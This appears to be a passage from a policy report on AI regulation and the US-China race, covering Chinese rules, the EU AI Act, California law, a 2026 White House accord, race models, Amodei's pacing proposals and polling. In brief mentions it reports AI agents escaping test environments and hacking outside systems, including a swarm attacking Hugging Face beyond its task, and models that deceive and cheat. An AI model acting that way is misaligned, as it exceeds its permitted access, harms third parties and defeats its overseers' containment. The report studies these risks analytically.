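| 31 August | Baidu opens Ernie Bot to the public |
| 17 October | Baidu announces Ernie 4.0 |

The Interim Measures were in force for only the last 16 days of Baidu's wait. Some older rules on online services already applied, but for most of that time Baidu was waiting to learn what the new system would require.

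Baidu kept developing models throughout the wait. It announced one new model during that time and another 47 days after the wait ended, and in the meantime it could learn from invited users and business customers. It did lose feedback from a mass audience, which might have improved the product sooner. The company reported that Ernie Bot answered more than 33 million questions on its first day. The models might have come faster without the rules, but there was no visible pause in development, and the Measures gave Baidu no reason to pause.

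The case is more encouraging about enforcement, because it shows that the Chinese government can restrain its own companies when it wants to. It made its most prominent AI company hold back a flagship product for weeks or months while American chatbots were spreading around the world. But it used that power to control content, and it has not shown that it would do the same to reassure the United States.

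### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Developers must document how a model works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, they must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

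The European Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so it is the nearest thing to a common rule for American and Chinese developers. But its compute threshold affects them differently. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4 took 50 times the threshold amount of compute, while most leading Chinese models of 2025, including R1, took less than half of it. The Commission can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. Unless it does so, R1's successors would have the lighter duties, and the Act exempts open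 models below the systemic-risk level from some of those.

European rules have changed where and when companies release products. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's older privacy law to make OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. Google left the EU out when it opened Bard to 180 countries and territories that May. It launched Bard in the EU in July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. Both companies kept developing their models and serving customers elsewhere.

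The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company makes them. A company that sells the same model to businesses and to an army owes the usual duties for the commercial product, but the Act does not govern how the army uses its version.

The exemption for research is less clear, and it may soon get its first serious test. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic and notes that Meta also disclosed one. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic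 and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing.

Those lawyers can point to a clause that excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and these companies meant to keep their tests inside one. In the Commission's favour, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. The exclusion also would not seem to apply to a model that was already on sale in Europe when the tests took place. If the Commission wins this argument, European law would cover at least some of what happens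 inside a laboratory, but it would only regulate the safety of testing and would not limit how fast anyone trains the next model.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires its parties to make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, along with Norway and several smaller European states. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025, but China has not signed.

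A state that signs the convention is not bound by it until it ratifies, and the United States has not ratified. The convention needed five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

The convention would do little about an arms race even if the United States and China both joined. It excludes national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. These terms made it easier for states with large armed forces and AI industries to sign.

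### American law, federal and state

The United States once had a federal rule on training AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests, but did not restrict the training. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

An order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The framework was still secret in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates urged the president to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

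Congress was discussing several AI bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft went much further. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws.

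Neither draft was close to becoming law that autumn. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas of an earlier House task force.

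States have filled part of the gap, mostly with laws on consumer chatbots and automated decisions. One California law requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are not human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is more relevant to a race. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Unlike the Chinese rules, the law covers systems that are not on the market. The plan must include models that a company uses only internally, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from that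 use. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

Older laws may cover more than the ones written for AI. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over its AI's hacking of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on California's computer-fraud statute and argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A hacking law that applies to everyone has no general exemption for product tests, so companies could start testing more carefully without any new regulation. But companies that can contain their tests properly would have little reason to slow down.

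### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not AI that far exceeds humans. Trump had adopted the term and ordered federal agencies that day to use it. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). No Chinese company took part.

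The two-page text, which carries the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of control. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company is to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
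3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same things;
4. appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text's only statement on legislation is that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The Accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg described it to reporters as a start. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, said afterwards that the companies had to work together to win, and to win safely.

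The administration has since begun to set up bodies to support the Accord. Trump planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to put the Accord into practice, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have such a body, but it can fine and expel them only because federal law requires most of them to belong. Without a similar law, an AI body would depend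 on its members' willingness to stay.

### Why audits would not slow the race

Unlike most chatbot laws, the Accord covers training as well as deployment. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) argues that the Accord will still not slow the race, because each company will have as much to gain from speed as before.

Gan models three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. Each one decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Slowing down gives safety research more time, so each month of delay removes some of the accumulated danger. Gan calls the amount removed V, the value of a month, and finds that it shrinks as the laboratories slow. They stop slowing at the point where

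- V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π, if they race
- V = r, if one rule sets the same pace for all of them.

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much they prefer earlier profits. The racing formula multiplies r by N because each laboratory bears only its own share of the loss its speed may cause. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize.

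In the main example, N is 3, r is 0.25 percent, κ is about 7.5 percent and π is one half. The racing value is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. A racing laboratory therefore refuses a month's delay unless the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the laboratories would jointly ask for. Audits don't change this threshold because they don't change N, r, κ or π.

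| Situation in the model | Compute spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three race, with 5% of compute on safety | 50% | 75% |
| All three race, with 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One laboratory almost stops, the others race | 35% at the others | 57% |
| Each counts all the danger that it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 6% |

The second row is Gan's estimate of what the Accord might achieve if audits pushed every company to spend five times as much of its compute on safety. The risk would fall by more than 20 percentage points, but the companies would use some of the added safety to go faster. When Gan instead assumes that safety research becomes more productive, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Turning the Accord into law would not change this unless the law also limited speed.

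The fourth row is relevant to the Senate's duty of care. In the model, a liability rule that made each company pay for all the danger it adds would cut the risk by more than half, even though the companies would still compete for the prize. But no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that had ruined everyone, so the rule would have to charge companies in advance, through insurance or penalties for risky conduct.

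The model also implies that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every discovery immediately, since none could get ahead. Chinese open-weight releases fall far short of that because they come months after the work, leave much of the method private, and don't oblige American companies to publish anything.

The figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent risk and the 18-month race from the AI Futures Project, and sets κ so that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and competition for the prize explains less of the racing. Below about 12 percent, that competition is no longer needed to explain racing at that speed. In surveys, AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though the questions were not specifically about a full-speed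 race. The common rule's 69-month timetable, with almost no capability research, also depends on ignoring what customers would lose by waiting for better models.

The objection to the Accord doesn't depend on those numbers, because the Accord's text sets no limit on speed. It could still slow development indirectly if an auditor found serious faults and the board held a model back until engineers had fixed them. Its regular meetings might also give the companies a place to discuss a common pace. But an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, so they would probably want the government's permission first. An American rule could bind all three of Gan's laboratories only if they were all American, and Moonshot would remain outside it.

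### Where the rules stop

| Instrument | Products on the market | Development | Military use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's Interim Measures | Registration and content rules | Exempt until a company serves the Chinese public | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Testing, documentation and incident reports | Disputed | Excluded |
| Council of Europe convention | Human-rights duties, once a state ratifies | Mostly exempt | Excluded |
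| California's frontier law | Published safety plans and incident reports | Reports on risks from internal use | No limits |
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Voluntary controls and audits, no limit on speed | No limits |

Regulators get most of their power over AI companies from controlling access to a market, which explains much of this pattern. A company has to accept their conditions to sell its product there, but it doesn't need market access just to train a model. Governments have also been careful not to restrict their own armed forces.

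Rules on products can affect the timing of releases, the part of the race that chatbot launches clearly influence. If Washington and Beijing both required several months of testing before a launch, companies would gain less by rushing. But neither government's law applies to the other's home market, and Ernie Bot's history suggests that laboratories would use the wait to build the next model.

Of the binding rules now in force, American export controls come closest to limiting AI development itself, but they target China and do not limit what American developers can build.

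## What governments, companies and the public say they would accept

A limit on the pace of AI development in one country would not bind companies in the other, such as Moonshot in China or OpenAI in the United States, so common rules depend on what both governments would accept. Americans have argued about this more urgently since 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Some want the two countries to slow down together. Others, including President Trump, want the United States to keep its lead. A third group expects the competition to continue and wants to make it less dangerous. Amodei's plan draws on all three positions, and people in each group have objected to parts of it.

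### Slow down together

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that an early pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, either Plan A or something stricter. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume their research, going as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the US government looked for ways to slow China down.

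The best argument for this position is that researchers may need more time to align superintelligent AI than the United States' lead over China allows. Lifland doubts that they are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to do it. The lead was probably four to eight months in mid-2026, so if researchers need many years, only a slowdown that includes China could last long enough.

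Pausing first would use up part of the American lead before China had promised anything. Whether the pause would work depends on whether the two governments are in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust game, an American pause makes it more reasonable for China to expect American restraint, and so to show restraint itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, China does better by continuing development and prolonging the talks. The AI Futures Project's fallback limits the damage only if American officials realise within a few months that the talks are failing, and diplomats don't usually give up that quickly.

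Some supporters of a joint agreement think it could work without goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each government would hold back because it was confident enough that the other was constrained too. Neither would have to risk pausing first, but the pact would need monitoring equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet.

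### Keep the lead

Trump argues that regulation would help China. "We are leading China, and all others," he wrote on social media on 14 September, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). He has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". On 13 September he dismissed people who warn about AI as "very negative forces", though he also said he favoured "guardrails". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety rules and that losing the American edge would be a "national security threat". Trump's 13 September remarks and Johnson's are reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters and Axios for them.

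Trump offers little argument for this position. Anthropic makes a fuller case in a paper that imagines two versions of 2028. In one, Washington tightens controls on chips, stops Chinese laboratories from copying American models and speeds up the use of AI in democracies. Democracies then have a commanding lead, which the paper puts at 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder. In the other, Washington fails to build on its advantage and China competes near the frontier. Anthropic prefers the first version partly because it would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest.

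Formal models give this argument some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows everyone's capabilities takes fewer risks when its nearest rival is further behind. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. Anthropic's chief executive says he would do this. Trump talks about the lead as the goal, so it is unclear when he would consider it large enough to slow down.

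Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading" means. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals, allies and supply lines. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. China might also react badly to an overwhelming American advantage, and the formal models' predictions differ on whether a country that far behind becomes more cautious or more reckless.

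The claim that regulation helps China is also too broad. It is strongest as an argument against a long American pause, but weak as an argument against requiring laboratories to admit outside evaluators, because that need not delay a model.

### Compete more safely

University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a commentary by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Washington fears that China would catch up if it slowed, and Beijing fears falling further behind. Zhang and Du conclude that neither country will slow down, but both have an interest in stopping AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software, supply chains and other countries. The United States could cooperate on this without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down.

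This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because a government benefits from containing an incident, such as a runaway hacking agent, even if its rival is racing. Disclosure is the exception. Zhang and Du point out that a company that reports a failure makes everyone safer, but it bears the burden and may show attackers a weakness. Governments would therefore probably need to agree on when to report failures.

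Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, argue that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each side to learn enough about the other's fears, and what it is doing about them, that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She also wants the talks kept separate from the trade dispute so that nobody uses catastrophic risks as bargaining chips. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press (in a report carried by ABC News) that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give their officials political room to work.

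People who want a slowdown can reply that these measures deal with accidents and misunderstandings but don't slow AI development. If safety research is falling behind, better incident reports will describe the problem without giving anyone more time to solve it. Zhang and Du would presumably answer that the extra time isn't available anyway.

Even modest talks arouse suspicion. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. But at a security conference in Beijing that month, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

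### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because laboratories were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

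Amodei thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense at the time, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from models that weak. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers would have something to study. An extra year or two, he argues, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He does not want to stop training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

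1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
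3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would overtake them, run the risks the Americans were avoiding and be able to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants Washington to refuse China advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access to data centres abroad and unauthorised distillation.

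Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. It notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Leading companies often like rules that keep every company in its current position, although that doesn't make the rules wrong.

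Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

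Anthropic thinks everyone should wait 60 to 90 days, but it was willing to wait 14 days alone. A commitment that puts a company at a disadvantage is better evidence of what it will accept than an essay, and this one suggests that Anthropic will accept a real but small disadvantage even if its rivals don't.

Amodei's second essay also supports three bills aimed at China and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees with this argument. But he thinks Amodei has to believe that careful engineering and moderate caution will make AI safe enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set an example.

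Amodei's view of a full pause is less clear. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. On 6 December he wrote on X that if a truly global, verifiable pause included China, "then yes, we should do it". *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (The News International, 2026) quotes the post, in which he also said such a pause was very unlikely, particularly a long one. Including China would answer only the first of his November objections. He may now think the extra safety is worth delaying the benefits, or he may have meant in November only that a pause without China was undesirable.

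### Beijing's replies

China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay within two days. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he called for open and inclusive development. The Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

The newspaper also interviewed Chinese researchers, who raised more specific objections. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of trying to hold China back and widen the American lead while admitting that he needs Chinese cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. In Chen's report, Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not be used to lock in an existing technological advantage,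 an objection similar to China's objection to nuclear limits.

The comments of three scholars quoted in a state newspaper are useful mainly as evidence of which objections Beijing is happy to see in print. They don't represent Chinese opinion as a whole, and editors presumably chose the scholars because they agreed. The objections concern fairness and containment, and none of the three said that the dangers of AI are imaginary or that China could never slow down.

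According to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry on 8 December whether China would agree to the kind of coordinated measure that Amodei had described two days earlier. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say whether it would. She said that governments should judge the right degree of regulation and promptly improve their safeguards against loss of control. She added that China backed practical cooperation on AI safety through the United Nations and similar bodies, leading to a global framework with broad support.

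Her answer leaves Beijing free to do almost anything. She does accept that loss of control is a problem for governments, and a government that denied this would have no reason to negotiate. The preference for the United Nations suits China, which wants support from developing nations and may not want Washington to set the agenda. But the UN is a poor route to a fast agreement between the two countries that build nearly all frontier models.

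### Can chip controls and cooperation go together?

Critics say Amodei's plan calls for seeking China's help while trying to weaken it. Shultz adds that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that his language worsens relations with the country whose cooperation matters most. In a television interview after the September essay, Amodei conceded only that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make bioweapons.

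Amodei thinks the export controls make the slowdown possible. If China does not slow down, a leader that is six months ahead can delay for six months before China draws level. He wants an extra year or two. The current lead of four to eight months is too short for that, but the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario would be enough. On this reasoning, export controls and security against theft provide the time that safety research needs, and the plan does not require China's consent until the last step.

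His prediction for that last step also requires little consent. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thinks a global slowdown is more realistic than a global pause. He expects democracies to adopt their own limits and export measures that constrain China, and China to restrain its own AI because powerful AI threatens the Communist Party. So far, Beijing has restricted chatbots but not the training of models, and a party that feared AI might still want the most powerful system for itself.

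The Cold War offers some support for Amodei, because it suggests that rivals can agree on arms limits despite an embargo. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the superpowers still signed SALT I and the INF Treaty in that period. But those treaties left the two sides with roughly comparable forces, whereas a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead would keep China behind. In Gan's model, a pact that favours the leader ends much sooner.

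Amodei could avoid part of this problem by offering to relax the chip controls in return for verified restraint, but in November he proposed to pursue coordination while "holding the line" on them. China's only reason to sign would then be to avoid catastrophe, which may be enough if its leaders fear one. His plan is consistent as a way for the Americans to slow down alone for a while, but it is a weak offer to Beijing.

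### How much time a waiting period buys

The waiting period is the easiest part of this dispute to put numbers on. A company that finishes a better model would have to leave it out of its AI research for a time and continue with older ones, so research slows without stopping. Lifland assumes that an American rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous, and estimates how far it would push back two milestones. His median estimates are:

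| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland expects much less from delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues. He estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The comparison suggests that a rule should limit how AI companies use their newest models internally, since delaying one training run achieves little if research for the next one continues.

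If China didn't slow at all, the two-month delay would use up between a quarter and half of an American lead of four to eight months. By the later milestone, the delay would have used up 44 percent of the lead in the best case and 125 percent in the worst, which would put China ahead. These figures are rough because estimates of the lead compare released models, while the waiting period affects models that companies use internally. Chinese laboratories would probably also slow somewhat, because they learn from American ones.

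The United States could therefore probably adopt a 60- to 90-day wait alone and still be the first to fully automate AI research. For this rule, at least, that weakens Trump's claim that regulation would hand the race to China. But on the same figures, a country can achieve little alone. Even a five-month delay is less than half of the extra year that Amodei would like, and far short of the many years that Lifland considers necessary. A longer wait would produce more delay, but China might then overtake the United States.

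All these figures come from a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. If AI research is harder to automate than the AI Futures Project expects, newer models will contribute less to it, so a rule against using them will matter less. There will also be more time for safety work even without a rule.

### What the public tells pollsters

Americans have told pollsters since 2023 that they would accept slower AI development. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, had YouGov ask voters whether they preferred to slow AI development down or speed it up. In 2025 Gallup asked adults to choose between keeping safety rules, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible.

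The best-known recent poll accompanied the superintelligence statement that the Future of Life Institute, organiser of the 2023 pause letter, published in October 2025. The institute had commissioned the poll shortly beforehand. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

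Surveys from China are scarcer. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Beijing, asked people in China about the pause letter.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, April 2023 | 566 people in China, online | Support for a six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 | About 27% in favour |
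| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible | 80% keep rules, 9% as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% either not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

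The table is weak evidence that Americans want to slow down and Chinese people don't. A six-month halt is a much more drastic proposal than "slowing down", and more than 90 percent of the Chinese respondents supported a framework of ethics, safety and governance for large models used in public services. The 566 Chinese respondents were also volunteers, not a representative sample of China's 1.4 billion people.

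The difference in public attitudes toward AI between the two countries is better established. When Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2024, 83 percent of respondents in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole, but that cannot easily explain a 44-point gap. If both governments slowed AI down, China's might disappoint a larger share of its citizens.

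International rules on AI are popular nearly everywhere. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States and China, in late 2024 and early 2025. About three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. But favouring international law in a questionnaire commits respondents to nothing, and they may have been thinking of privacy or fake videos rather than a cap on AI training.

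Wording matters even more when a question mentions a foreign rival. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. However, the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent who wanted above all to beat China could have chosen it for that reason.

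The 64 percent in the superintelligence poll includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it is proven safe. The second group could include people who expect that proof next year. The poll also doesn't measure support for an American ban that China ignored, the case on which Trump and his critics disagree. None of these surveys used the same question to measure American and Chinese support for a joint slowdown with inspections.

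Polls suggest that an American president who signed an agreement with Beijing would probably not face majority opposition at first, although opponents would soon call it a gift to China. This broad support has not led Congress to pass a law, perhaps because few people base their vote on the issue. In China, public opinion has an even weaker link to policy, and people may hesitate to tell a pollster that the government is moving too fast or too slowly. All of these polls predate the hacking incidents of 2026, so they are probably a poor guide to how worried people are now.

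### When experts play the two governments

Role-play is closer to the real choice, because players must respond to a rival who is also responding to them. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere developed, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. They decide what to research, how much to spend on safety and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences.

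In 2024 the organisers described what they had learned from 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the imagined world, and the facilitators considered international cooperation crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. The security of AI laboratories against theft and hacking repeatedly proved critical. Companies' interests often clashed with their governments', and an unexpected crisis could completely change a game's direction.

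Experts who play these roles in the games don't always treat the race as unstoppable, which counts a little against the view that an agreement is unthinkable. Agreements in the games are hard to keep intact, which fits the formal models and the arms control record. But the organisers reported recurring themes from facilitators' experience, so we can't tell from their account what share of games ended in a lasting deal. That share wouldn't be a forecast anyway, because the designers decide how dangerous fast development is, and sensible players will look for a treaty if the rules make reckless AI likely to destroy everyone.

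The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises to help prepare *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario has two endings, one in which the Americans keep racing and one in which they slow down. The exercises helped the group imagine how officials might behave, but they aren't independent evidence for its later proposals, because the same people ran the games and drew the lessons.

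Casting is another weakness of these role-playing exercises. When a British or American expert plays Xi Jinping, the result shows what Westerners expect from Beijing, which may be wrong in ways that nobody in the room would notice. The players also risk nothing, because they don't face an election or a party congress and don't have to justify giving up a national lead to Nvidia's shareholders or the military.

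Real officials sometimes take part in war games too, and then ignore the results. In 1964, senior American officials played the Sigma war games on Vietnam, in which bombing the North failed to make Hanoi give up and drew the United States into a larger war. The United States still began its bombing campaign in March 1965.

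## What states have agreed on AI since 2023

Diplomacy is a more direct test than a poll or a war game because officials have to answer for what they agree to. It is still imperfect, since governments keep some understandings private and the two sides sometimes describe the same agreement differently. A promise that appears in both governments' texts is therefore stronger evidence than one that a single official mentions to a reporter.

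By early December 2026, the United States and China had jointly accepted a good deal of language about risk, a channel for reporting incidents, and one or perhaps two restrictions on military use, but no limit on developing AI.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

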